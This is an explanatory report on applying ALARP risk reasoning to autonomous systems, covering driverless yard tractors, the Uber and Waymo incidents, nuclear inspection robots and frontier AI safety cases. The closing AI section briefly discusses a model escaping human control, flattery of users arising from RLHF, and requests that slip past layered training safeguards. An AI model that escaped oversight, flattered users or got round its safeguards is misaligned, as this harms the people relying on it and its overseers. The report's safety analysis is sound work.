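> Our driverless tractors could strike people on foot. The yearly risk of death is about 1 in 10,000 for the average worker and 1 in 3,000 for the most exposed, which is tolerable only if it is ALARP. The yard follows relevant good practice. We looked for further controls with the yard's workers and mechanics, starting with ways to keep people and tractors apart. We have repainted the crossings and moved the tool store. We will also fit an independent laser stop, fence the canteen crossing, and halt all tractors in a zone before a mechanic enters it. The tractors will run at a lower speed until the laser has passed its trials. We rejected three other controls, judging each by the risk that will remain after the ones we adopted. Fencing the rest of the yard would cost 77 times its benefit, because the laser should already prevent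 almost all of the same strikes. A permanently lower speed would cost at least 180 times its benefit, even if it removed all the remaining risk. A remote supervisor would cost at least 400 times the benefit, even if the supervisor never made a mistake. The operations manager will review these decisions every year, and immediately if the laser misses a person, the tractors' software changes, or the yard outside the canteen crossing has four conflicts in a year.

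The last two refusals are based on comparing the cost with the £2,200 of risk that remains after the laser and the canteen fence are in place. No plausible error in the value of injuries would now reverse them. The canteen fence and the temporary speed limit are the closest decisions. An owner who used Locke's factor of 3 could refuse both, but would still have to fit the laser.

### How published safety cases choose between options

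The study of EDF Energy's power stations is a close real-world parallel, although it deals with harm to the environment. For each of four stations, a team compared the equipment with current standards, listed possible improvements, and estimated their costs in a workshop. The lists contained up to 56 options. Between one and four options per station remained, at a total cost of £60,000 to £130,000 per station.

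One of the refusals was based on the same upper bound that the yard's supervisor used. Staff at the fourth station had favoured a large separator to catch oil before it reached the sea. Reducing all the station's spill risk to a broadly acceptable level could justify spending at most about £410,000, but the cheapest separator cost £750,000. Davy and colleagues add that the station may still have other reasons to build one.

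Cost-effectiveness did not always decide which control the team recommended. For a water-treatment chemical at the first station, the team recommended a control that was not the best value for money, because it left the least risk and its cost was not grossly disproportionate. This follows HSE's rule that a duty holder may not choose a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

Two of the study's simplifications would cause problems if applied to the yard. The team left out operating costs because it expected them to be small compared with construction costs. In the yard, operating costs account for almost all the cost of the supervisor and the lower speed, so omitting them would make both controls look nearly free. The team also lowered its disproportion factors in whole-number steps as the total risk fell. After it chose two controls at the second station, the most it could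 justify spending on a dedicated delivery vehicle dropped from £61,000 to £41,000. The vehicle cost £50,000, so its cost became grossly disproportionate. Lowering the factor as risk falls is reasonable, since HSE wants a higher factor for a higher risk, but a decision that depends on a rounding step is fragile. Rushton and Finch similarly warn about decisions that a small change in interest rates would reverse.

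Reactor designers often have to choose between options before anyone can estimate the costs and risks well. Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Case Chapter 24* (2023), part of the safety case for a small nuclear reactor, bases the method on how complex and significant the decision is. For minor decisions, the team lists advantages and disadvantages. For moderate ones, it rates each option red, amber or green. For major ones, it uses a Pugh matrix, which scores each option against a reference design on a set of weighted criteria. The 20 criteria cover business aims as well as safety, security and the environment. Senior engineers agree the weights for the whole project so that teams cannot adjust them to favour a particular option.

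Scores are useful for narrowing down designs, but they cannot show gross disproportion. Suppose the port company gives safety a weight of 3, throughput 3 and cost 2, and scores each option as better or worse than the present yard. Fences gain 3 for safety but lose 3 for throughput and 2 for cost, for a total of −2, which is worse than doing nothing. They would get the same score whether they cost £15,000 or £1.5 million. An owner who used such a matrix would still have to explain why the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

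### Recording the refusals

ONR expects duty holders to list the options and justify the criteria they used to choose between them. Rolls-Royce SMR keeps a register that records each design decision with a unique number, a summary of the outcome, the options considered, the rationale, an owner and a status. The yard could use the same fields and add the figures behind each refusal and the events that would reopen it. Without those, a manager reviewing a later proposal to remove the laser might see that the company had refused the fences but not that the refusal depended on the laser.

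Rushton and Finch note that new employees and inspectors tend to ask the same questions as their predecessors, and that a company with poor records has to work out the answers again each time. In their outline of the process, the company reconsiders each rejected measure at the next review.

The record also has to reach the people who make the decisions. Rushton and Finch describe a case in which a safety report listed only the company's safety manager and the control room as recipients, which left it unclear how the directors had come to approve it. In the yard, the operations manager and the mechanics both need copies, because the mechanics will be the first to know if the laser is often dirty.

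The date of the argument also matters, because Asquith held in *Edwards* that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice before the accident. Rushton and Finch infer that, on a strict reading, only a defence prepared in advance will help the accused. If a tractor kills someone outside the canteen crossing, a dated record of why the fence stopped there will be a much stronger defence than a calculation made for the trial.

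## Common errors when ALARP is applied to autonomous systems

The container yard's argument works because the owner tests the laser, counts the conflicts and records which refusals depend on which controls. Many risk assessments lack such checks. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* uses 26 case studies to contrast sound examples with mistakes HSE has encountered. Autonomy makes some mistakes easier to commit and harder to notice. Most of the well-documented cases involving autonomous systems concern American robotaxis and test cars. American law does not require an ALARP argument, so these cases show how a premise of such an argument can be false, but not that a company broke an ALARP duty.

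### Citing good practice that does not fit

Suppose the developer of a mobile warehouse robot cites a standard for fixed factory robots, which requires an emergency stop button on the machine. The button protects the operator of a fixed robot because the operator stands beside the machine, but it does little for a worker whom a mobile robot approaches from behind. The developer complies with the requirement, but the control has almost no effect on the main hazard.

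Standards written for autonomous machines avoid this mismatch but are based on less experience. Good practice can replace detailed analysis only where people have already weighed the options, which nobody can have done for a machine that has barely entered service. In 2018 Menon and Alexander found no applicable standard that fully addressed the safety of driverless cars. They added that commercial rivalry can keep companies from sharing known problems, which makes best practice hard to establish. Newer standards have filled part of the gap, but complying with one may be weak evidence about the remaining risk if, like UL 4600, it leaves the developer to define "safe".

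A developer applying an existing standard to an autonomous system should write down what each clause assumes, such as a driver, a fence or a trained operator within reach. Where an assumption is false, the developer should claim no credit for that clause and look for another control. Much of the standard will usually still apply, since a robot's battery and wiring can catch fire whether or not a person is steering. HSE expects duty holders in novel situations to build on good practice with more formal methods rather than discard it.

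Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from Britain's offshore trade body, accepts good practice alone as the basis for a decision only when there is high certainty about the risks and how to manage them. For novel technology it expects a more precautionary approach. An HSE circular, since withdrawn, explained that under this approach a duty holder facing large uncertainty should adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. A developer with no accident data therefore has a weaker case for refusing a control than an established operator does.

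### Relying on a human supervisor

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

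The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a marked crossing. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an imminent collision that it could avoid only by braking harder than its design limit. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for a second in this situation and rely on the operator to respond. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

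The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The operator's supervision could therefore have worked as a control, but it was not available when it was needed.

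Uber had reasons to expect inattention from its operator. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely needs them, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency. This operator had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. Improving the software can make the problem worse, because an operator who intervenes once a month has less reason to stay alert than one who intervenes every hour.

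The car also had a control, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, that Uber's system disabled whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the braking might have performed worse on the night.

Uber and Volvo had two technical reasons for disabling Volvo's braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and the engineers decided when each system should take priority, which solved both problems. Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash with Volvo's braking switched on. The control was therefore feasible, and an ALARP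 argument would have had to justify leaving it out. If Uber had cited the operator as its justification, it would have been relying on a control whose effectiveness it had hardly measured.

A remote supervisor can also cancel a safe action by the software, whereas the supervisor in Tempe failed to correct the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. There was no crash.

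An estimate of a supervisor's effectiveness has to subtract the errors the supervisor introduces. Suppose remote agents correct 90 of every 100 dangerous errors but introduce 30 new ones by sending on cars that had stopped correctly. They then remove 60% of the risk, not 90%. Direct steering by a remote agent adds another hazard. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that Tesla has reported a crash formally classified as a remote operator collision.

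Crash counts alone do not measure how well safety monitors prevent crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, identified 16 crashes of cars using Avride's driving software, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The count shows that monitors do not prevent every crash, but it cannot be used to calculate the share they prevent because it leaves out the crashes they avoided.

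A duty holder claiming credit for a supervisor should specify what the supervisor will notice, what will draw their attention to it and how long they will have to respond. Unannounced trials can then measure how often supervisors succeed. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time to keep them watching.

A remote agent should be able to stop a car on their own judgement but should need independent confirmation before overriding a stop, for example from a second agent or a sensor that reads a bus's signals. Some cars will then block the road for longer, and the duty holder should weigh that delay as it would the drawbacks of any other control.

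### Assuming that the automation will handle other faults

Developers often add driving software to a vehicle that another company designed for a human driver. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how this can invalidate the original safety analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a fault by its severity, people's exposure to it, and its controllability, which is how well a driver could prevent harm once it occurs. If the driver can probably cope, the standard allows a less reliable part.

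Drivers compensate for more vehicle failures than designers of automation may realise. They press the brake pedal harder when power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, and stop by ambient light when the headlights go out. Without a driver, the software has to do all of this. Its developers may not know what the vehicle's designers assumed about the driver if they have no access to the original analysis.

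An illustrative calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that brake assistance fails once in 10 million hours and that 9 in 10 drivers would still stop safely:

- With a driver: 1 in 10 million × 1/10 = one dangerous failure per 100 million hours
- With software that cannot compensate: one dangerous failure per 10 million hours

The part is as reliable as before, but the risk is ten times higher. A safety case that cites the vehicle's compliance with ISO 26262 would still appear to cover the fault.

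Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining or reconstructing the vehicle's controllability assumptions, then showing that the automation can do what the driver did. A team without access to the assumptions should analyse the vehicle's parts for faults that need a response. It should also treat defects reported on comparable production vehicles as credible, since they have already happened. These defects include unintended acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel.

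An ALARP argument should list each task the driver used to do as a separate control, so that the developer can compare ways to replace it. Software that detects weak braking and applies the brakes harder may be cheap, while a second brake circuit may be more dependable. The same check is useful for a robot built on a commercial chassis or a ship converted to sail without a crew, because somebody on board used to smell smoke, hear a failing bearing or tighten a loose hatch.

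### Using cost to remove a control

Suppose the yard's laser breaks beyond repair when the tractors have one year of service left. With the canteen fence in place, a new laser would cost £60,000 and prevent harm worth about £4,200 that year. The cost is about 14 times the benefit, which exceeds a disproportion factor of 10, so by this calculation the owner seems to be allowed to manage without a laser.

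Oil & Gas UK rejects "reverse ALARP", the use of cost-benefit analysis to justify not reinstating a control. It reasons that since the company installed the control in the first place, reinstating it must be good practice, which a cost-benefit analysis cannot override. It allows an exception if the original reason for the control has changed, for example because the company has eliminated the hazard. In its withdrawn circular, HSE also regarded relaxing a control as exceptional, giving the examples of a substance that proves far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

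The reasoning has gaps, because a cautious company may install more than good practice requires, and it will hesitate to try an extra control that it can never remove. A better justification for the rule is that it gives owners a reason to maintain their controls. If a plant's short remaining life excused a broken control, the owner could neglect maintenance, wait for the control to fail, and then extend the plant's life one year at a time. In the yard, the owner can look for a used laser, hire one or retire the tractors early.

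Uber removed a control from its test programme for operational reasons, although nobody presented this as an ALARP argument. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person. NTSB found that the change made the driver's work more demanding and removed a layer of protection. A second person in the car might also have noticed the driver using a phone.

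Companies that develop robotaxis intend to remove the safety driver eventually. This is compatible with the objection to reverse ALARP, provided the company shows that the car is at least as safe without the driver. Savings on wages are irrelevant to this. A clean record with the driver on board is weak evidence, because the driver may have prevented crashes. If a fleet covers a million miles without a crash but drivers took over 50 times, the company should investigate how many of those takeovers prevented a collision. If ten did, the software would have crashed ten times in a million miles without the drivers.

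### Splitting hazards and overlooking the fleet

Splitting a hazard into many situations can make each risk look broadly acceptable when the total is not. Suppose a team assessing a delivery robot divides "the robot hits a pedestrian" into 20 situations, such as a child at a kerb, a wheelchair user in rain and a jogger at dusk. For the most exposed resident, the yearly risk of death from each is 1 in 2 million. This is below HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risks, 1 in a million, so the team does not assess the situations further. But the 20 risks add up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the boundary.

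A duty holder can make risk look smaller in the same way by dividing it among people instead of hazards. If ten mechanics take turns at a job that one used to do, each has a tenth of the risk, but the expected number of deaths is the same. Splitting hazards is still useful for finding controls, since the jogger and the child may need different ones. The team should first estimate the risk of hitting any pedestrian, then check that the risks from the separate hazards add up to it.

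A careless driver endangers people near one car, but a software fault in an autonomous fleet is present in every car that runs the software. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). If a fault like this appears once in a million days of driving, the developer of a single car will probably never see it. In a fleet of 4,000, it will appear about once every eight months.

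Fleet size also changes which controls are reasonably practicable. Developing a software fix costs about the same for ten cars as for 10,000, but the benefit grows with every car. Suppose a fault kills one person per 500 million miles, each car drives 50,000 miles a year for five years, and a complete fix costs £5 million. At £2 million per prevented death, the fix is worth £200 per car per year.

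| Cars in the fleet | Benefit over five years | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £100,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | £1 million | 5 |
| 4,000 | £4 million | 1.25 |

With a factor of 10, a company with 100 cars may refuse the fix, but one with 1,000 must make it. A start-up that grows from 100 cars to 1,000 has to reopen the decision, even if the car and the fault are the same. An assessment of a single vehicle would not reveal this. The duty holder should state the fleet size for which each refusal is valid, and should count planned cars as well as those already on the road.

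Growth can also overload a shared control. Suppose 40 remote agents support 4,000 cars and 1% of the cars need help at any moment, so each agent has one car to deal with. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and a quarter of the fleet needs help, each agent has 25. The agents should be credited as a control in a power cut only if the cars can wait safely without them.

### Moving risk onto other people

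A control can reduce the total risk while increasing it for one group. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of a seabed isolation valve, which protects a platform's crew but endangers the divers who install it. With autonomous vehicles, such a transfer may be hidden in the software's settings. Menon and Alexander point out in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a more sensitive detector misses fewer objects but makes the car brake for some that do not exist, which can cause other collisions. They also observe that the developers who choose the setting are not exposed to the risk.

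The remedy is to give each group its own row in the list of controls. If a software change would save passengers but kill more pedestrians, the extra pedestrian deaths appear as a new hazard that needs its own controls, such as a lower speed near crossings. A developer who looks for a way to keep most of the benefit to passengers without the harm to pedestrians may find one.

Some developers might want to offset present risk against future lives saved. Menon and Alexander cite research estimating that releasing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than conventional ones would prevent 500,000 more deaths over fifty years than a more cautious policy would. They consider it outside current good practice to accept a higher risk now for a later benefit.

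The estimate may be a reason to permit driverless cars early, but it is a poor reason to leave out a control. It assumes the cars are already safer than conventional ones, which nobody had shown for Uber's prototype. It also concerns the harm caused by delay, and many controls cause little or no delay. A second operator in each car would have meant fewer test cars for the same staff, but would not have stopped the programme. The crash stopped it for nine months, and when Uber returned to public roads, it limited itself to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

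A developer who wants to rely on future benefits should show how long the control would delay the release and how many lives would be lost because of the delay. The developer should present this comparison separately, alongside the ALARP argument, so that ministers and the public can judge it. Subtracting lives saved in the future from the present risk would hide who bears the risk and who benefits.

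### Treating approval as final

NHTSA began an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

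The safety engineer Philip Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. The Austin incident in January suggests one reason. The robotaxi stopped, so better detection of buses would not have helped. It drove on because of the remote agent's answer, and changing only the driving software leaves remote assistance unchanged.

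A developer should treat a fix as a new control whose effectiveness is still unknown. If Waymo wanted to show that its cars illegally pass stopped school buses at most once in 1,000 encounters, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, by the rule of three. These should include encounters in which a car asks for help. The developer should also decide in advance how many violations would make it withdraw the cars from the area.

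Local authorities in Austin asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts, and Waymo refused because it had concluded that the update was sufficient. Under ALARP, outperforming human drivers would not be enough. Waymo would also have to show that the cost of even a partial suspension, such as keeping robotaxis off certain streets while buses pick up children, was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. That restriction might cost only a few fares, and Waymo could lift it once it had evidence that the fix worked.

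The operating environment can change as well as the software. The construction zones that led to Waymo's June recall show that a road can fall outside the operating domain overnight even if the service area on the map stays the same. New controls also become available, and existing ones get cheaper. A company that refused a £3,500 thermal camera because its benefit could justify only £3,000 has to reconsider when the price falls to £2,900. In its withdrawn circular, HSE expected duty holders to adopt new safety technology unless they could demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally".

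A robotaxi company should reconsider its decision to reject a safety measure after events such as a software release, a move into a new city, an increase in fleet size, a change in how remote agents work, or a report from another company of the failure that the measure addresses. A yearly review is too slow for a company that updates its software every month, but after each change the company can recheck only the claims affected and keep the rest of the argument.

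### Robots on nuclear sites

Nuclear operators can avoid several of these errors by placing the most important protection outside the robot. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents an outline safety case, written with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd, for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel more than 10 metres deep. The robot uses machine learning to recognise images and navigate. The main hazard analysed is a collision with the pond's structure or contents.

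An autonomous robot's own design mostly serves to make an accident less likely. The barriers that protect people once something has gone wrong are usually external, and might include shielding, ventilation and rules about who may be nearby. They work the same way whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network controls the robot. The task and the site typically determine how much harm is possible. A nuclear site is also a controlled place, without the children, cyclists and roadworks that a robotaxi meets.

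One of the two ways Anderson and Dennis propose to prevent collisions is to surround the robot with "cat's whiskers", thin feelers that press a switch when they touch something and cut power to the propellers. This crude guard can stop the robot but cannot steer it away. However, engineers can predict how it will behave and estimate how often it will fail, because it is simple and shares no sensors or software with the navigation system.

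The guard makes the argument easier to support with evidence. Suppose the operator wants no more than one collision in 1,000 missions. With the navigation software alone, the operator would need about 3,000 missions without a collision. If the robot also has whiskers that fail 1 time in 100, the operator can meet the target even if the software lets the robot touch something in 1 mission in 10. Supporting those two rates would take about 30 missions without contact and about 300 successful whisker tests. The tests have to cover the robot's full speed, because a robot that approaches too fast could still hit the wall after the power is cut.

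The software still matters a little because if the robot touches things constantly, the switches will wear out and the operator may be tempted to disable them. Anderson and Dennis therefore make a minimal claim for the robot's ordinary navigation, but no safety claim for its machine-learned parts.

Their other proposal would let the robot steer around an obstacle. An independent sensor, such as sonar, works alongside the image classifier, and a warning from either triggers avoidance. The classifier therefore cannot cancel the sensor's warning. Waymo's cars lacked this protection when the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. A separate program then chooses the manoeuvre by following explicit rules. Engineers can check these rules with model checking, which looks for any state the program can reach that breaks a requirement. If the manoeuvre takes too long, a timer can stop the robot.

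Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use the whiskers now, but the tools for the rule-based method were not mature enough in 2023. The whiskers also deal with only one hazard. A robot that stops in the middle of a pond may be hard to recover, and anyone who fetches it may receive a dose of radiation. The operator might also need a tether, which could get caught on something. Because the robot is hypothetical, parts of its safety case are placeholders, so the case shows how an argument could be built but not that a real robot has passed an assessment.

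External barriers are less useful where the robot has to share space with the people it might hurt, as a robotaxi does. But a developer can still look for simple limits outside the learned software, such as a low maximum speed in a car park or a separate emergency brake like Volvo's.

### Demanding too much proof

A duty holder can also err by keeping a robot out of service until it is proven almost perfect, while people continue to do the job by hand at greater risk. This error is hard to document because accident investigators examine the equipment that was in use and may never hear of the robot that could have replaced the workers. Duty holders are tempted to make it because approving a robot feels like a decision someone can be blamed for, while continuing as before does not. The legal duty covers both choices. If a robot could reduce a risk to workers, it is a control, and the duty holder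 needs a reason for refusing it.

Suppose that ten workers survey a fuel pond by hand and each receives 2 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year from the task. A robot would do the survey instead. Anderson and Dennis put the consequence of a collision at less than 2 mSv. Assume, pessimistically, that the robot collides with something once a year and that two workers receive 2 mSv each. By the rule of thumb of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the expected deaths are:

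- By hand: 10 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year
- By robot: 2 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0002 a year

Even with a collision every year, the robot removes 80% of the risk of surveying by hand. Suppose a reviewer asks for a £500,000 programme of formal verification that would take three years and eliminate the collisions. Over ten years of use, it would prevent 0.002 expected deaths. At £4 million per death prevented, which includes HSE's doubling for cancer, the benefit is £8,000, and the programme would cost about 62 times that. Workers would continue the survey by hand during the verification, which would add 0.0024 expected deaths, more than the programme would prevent.

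Further proof is therefore subject to the same test as any other measure. Menon and colleagues note that more evidence changes how well the duty holder knows the risk, not the risk itself, and that there is no consensus on how to weigh confidence in an ALARP argument. One workable rule is to ask whether the evidence could change the decision. In this example, it could only if the robot might do at least five times more harm than the pessimistic estimate. If a serious accident that nobody has analysed, such as damage to a fuel container, could cause that much harm, the reviewer should ask for evidence about that accident instead of more proof about ordinary collisions.

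Anderson and Dennis argue that autonomy alone does not always require new protection. The hazard analysis should come first, so that the safety system is neither over-engineered nor unnecessary.

This reasoning resembles the argument for releasing driverless cars early, but it is much stronger for the pond robot. The workers whom the robot might hit are among those who now receive the dose, the benefit begins on the first day, and a dosimeter can measure it. The comparison should still include other options, such as a robot that a person steers from behind a shield. That robot might remove the same dose without machine learning, in which case the site operator would have to explain why it needs the autonomous one.

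## ALARP for general-purpose AI models

The pond robot has one job in one place, so its operator can list most of what might go wrong. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, may write a wedding speech, edit a hospital's software and answer a question about nerve agents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that the number of applications makes the risk of such a model intractable to evaluate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, that model may also change without notice.

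This undermines premise 1, that the duty holder has found the foreseeable hazards. Khlaaf proposes defining an operating domain for each application, as car makers do. A hospital could then make an ALARP argument for a model that only summarises patients' notes. The model's developer cannot do this for every customer, but can start from a harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and ask which controls prevent it in any product. Most work on safety cases for "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose models) takes this approach, starting from a short list of catastrophic harms.

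### The criticism from safety engineering

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched a safety case in which the developer argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe because tests show that it lacks the necessary capabilities. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that such arguments come too late. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the test planes didn't crash. They also criticise how some published examples are constructed. In one, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

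The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. But the criticism matters for ALARP because some controls are available only early on. Before training, a developer can filter dangerous documents out of the data, whereas removing the knowledge from a trained model is much harder.

Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities also stop holding as models improve, as Buhl and colleagues predicted. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were reaching the top level on the company's own scale of hacking ability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer whose models are that capable has to show that its controls work.

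### An example of residual risk

Feakins and colleagues illustrate residual risk with a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learns about these weapons from training data that is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. Because RLHF is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer may then accept more flattery of users as a side effect of RLHF.

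In the example, the developer rightly tries elimination before reduction, but this is not yet an ALARP argument. The risk the developer accepts is flattery, a new hazard that one of the controls introduces. The developer does not establish how much risk of weapons advice remains or whether it is tolerable. They also reject no options, so there is no sacrifice to weigh.

An inspector would ask about partial filtering of the training data, which Feakins and colleagues mention elsewhere in their paper. The inspector would also ask whether the two training methods fail together, because both act on the same model and one cleverly worded request might get past both.

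### When the possible loss has no limit

Some researchers fear that an advanced model could escape human control and kill everyone. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of this would make the severity "appear to be infinite". They propose ALARP as a solution because it lets a developer deploy a model once the sacrifice needed to reduce risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

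The gross disproportion test fails if the loss is treated as infinite. The benefit of a control is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss. With an infinite loss, even the smallest reduction has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every filter that might help at all. It would also have to abandon the model, since that is a control with a finite cost.

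Even that conclusion no longer holds if abandoning the model also carries a tiny chance of catastrophe, for example because a less careful rival takes the lead. The developer then has to subtract one infinite quantity from another, which is undefined.

Counting only the people now alive avoids the infinity. At £2 million per death, the loss of eight billion people comes to £16 quadrillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most a developer would have to spend on a control depends on how much it reduces the probability of extinction:

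| Reduction in probability | Expected deaths prevented | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | £160 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | £160 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | £160,000 |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these rows, so the formula's answer is only the analyst's guess about probability, converted into pounds.

The upper limit on tolerable risk could settle the question instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes ALARP as a duty that applies below such a limit. A developer whose risk of causing extinction is above the limit has to stop, however large the sacrifice.

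The right limit is hard to determine. Scaling HSE's limit for major accidents in inverse proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year for extinction. But HSE warns that its limit may not suit even a burst dam, and no test could show that a model met the extinction limit.

ALARP can still help a developer choose between controls against the same catastrophe, because the catastrophe's size and likelihood cancel out of the comparison. Suppose one filter removes half the risk for £1 million and another removes a tenth of it for £10 million. The first gives 50 times as much risk reduction per pound, whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone. But the developer cannot use this comparison to decide when to stop adding controls.

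### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. In 2024 they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because developers can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks.

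Other industries have no agreed risk limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on how often accidents that kill 1,000 people may occur. The British authorities treated a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in 1 billion, which is 100,000 times as strict.

In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to support that figure. A developer who somehow met the limit would have little left to do under ALARP. If the event would kill exactly 1,000 people, the whole remaining risk would be worth £200 a year:

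1/10,000,000 × 1,000 × £2,000,000 = £200

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most £2,000 a year on further controls. In this case the limit protects the public, and the ALARP test adds almost no further protection.

Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Internal advisers recommend safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules.

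OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. HSE's limit for major accidents also uses 50 deaths, but pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Without a frequency, OpenAI's threshold defines which harms matter but not how much risk of them is acceptable.

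Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining their own criteria for acceptable risk and to holding back a model that does not meet them. Koessler and colleagues note that the AI Act requires the measures in the code to be "proportionate to the risks". This test is weaker than the British one because it requires only plain proportionality.

### OpenAI's safety cases

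OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

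By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review before each move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse after release. The argument for a low residual risk is that one layer of protection should catch what another misses.

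Layered safeguards support a claim of low residual risk only to the extent that the layers fail independently. An ALARP argument would also have to list the further controls that OpenAI considered and explain why the cost of each was grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction it offered. Describing the risk as "sufficiently minimized" does not show this, since the company may judge a risk small enough while a cheap control remains unused.

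### A survey of 27 measures

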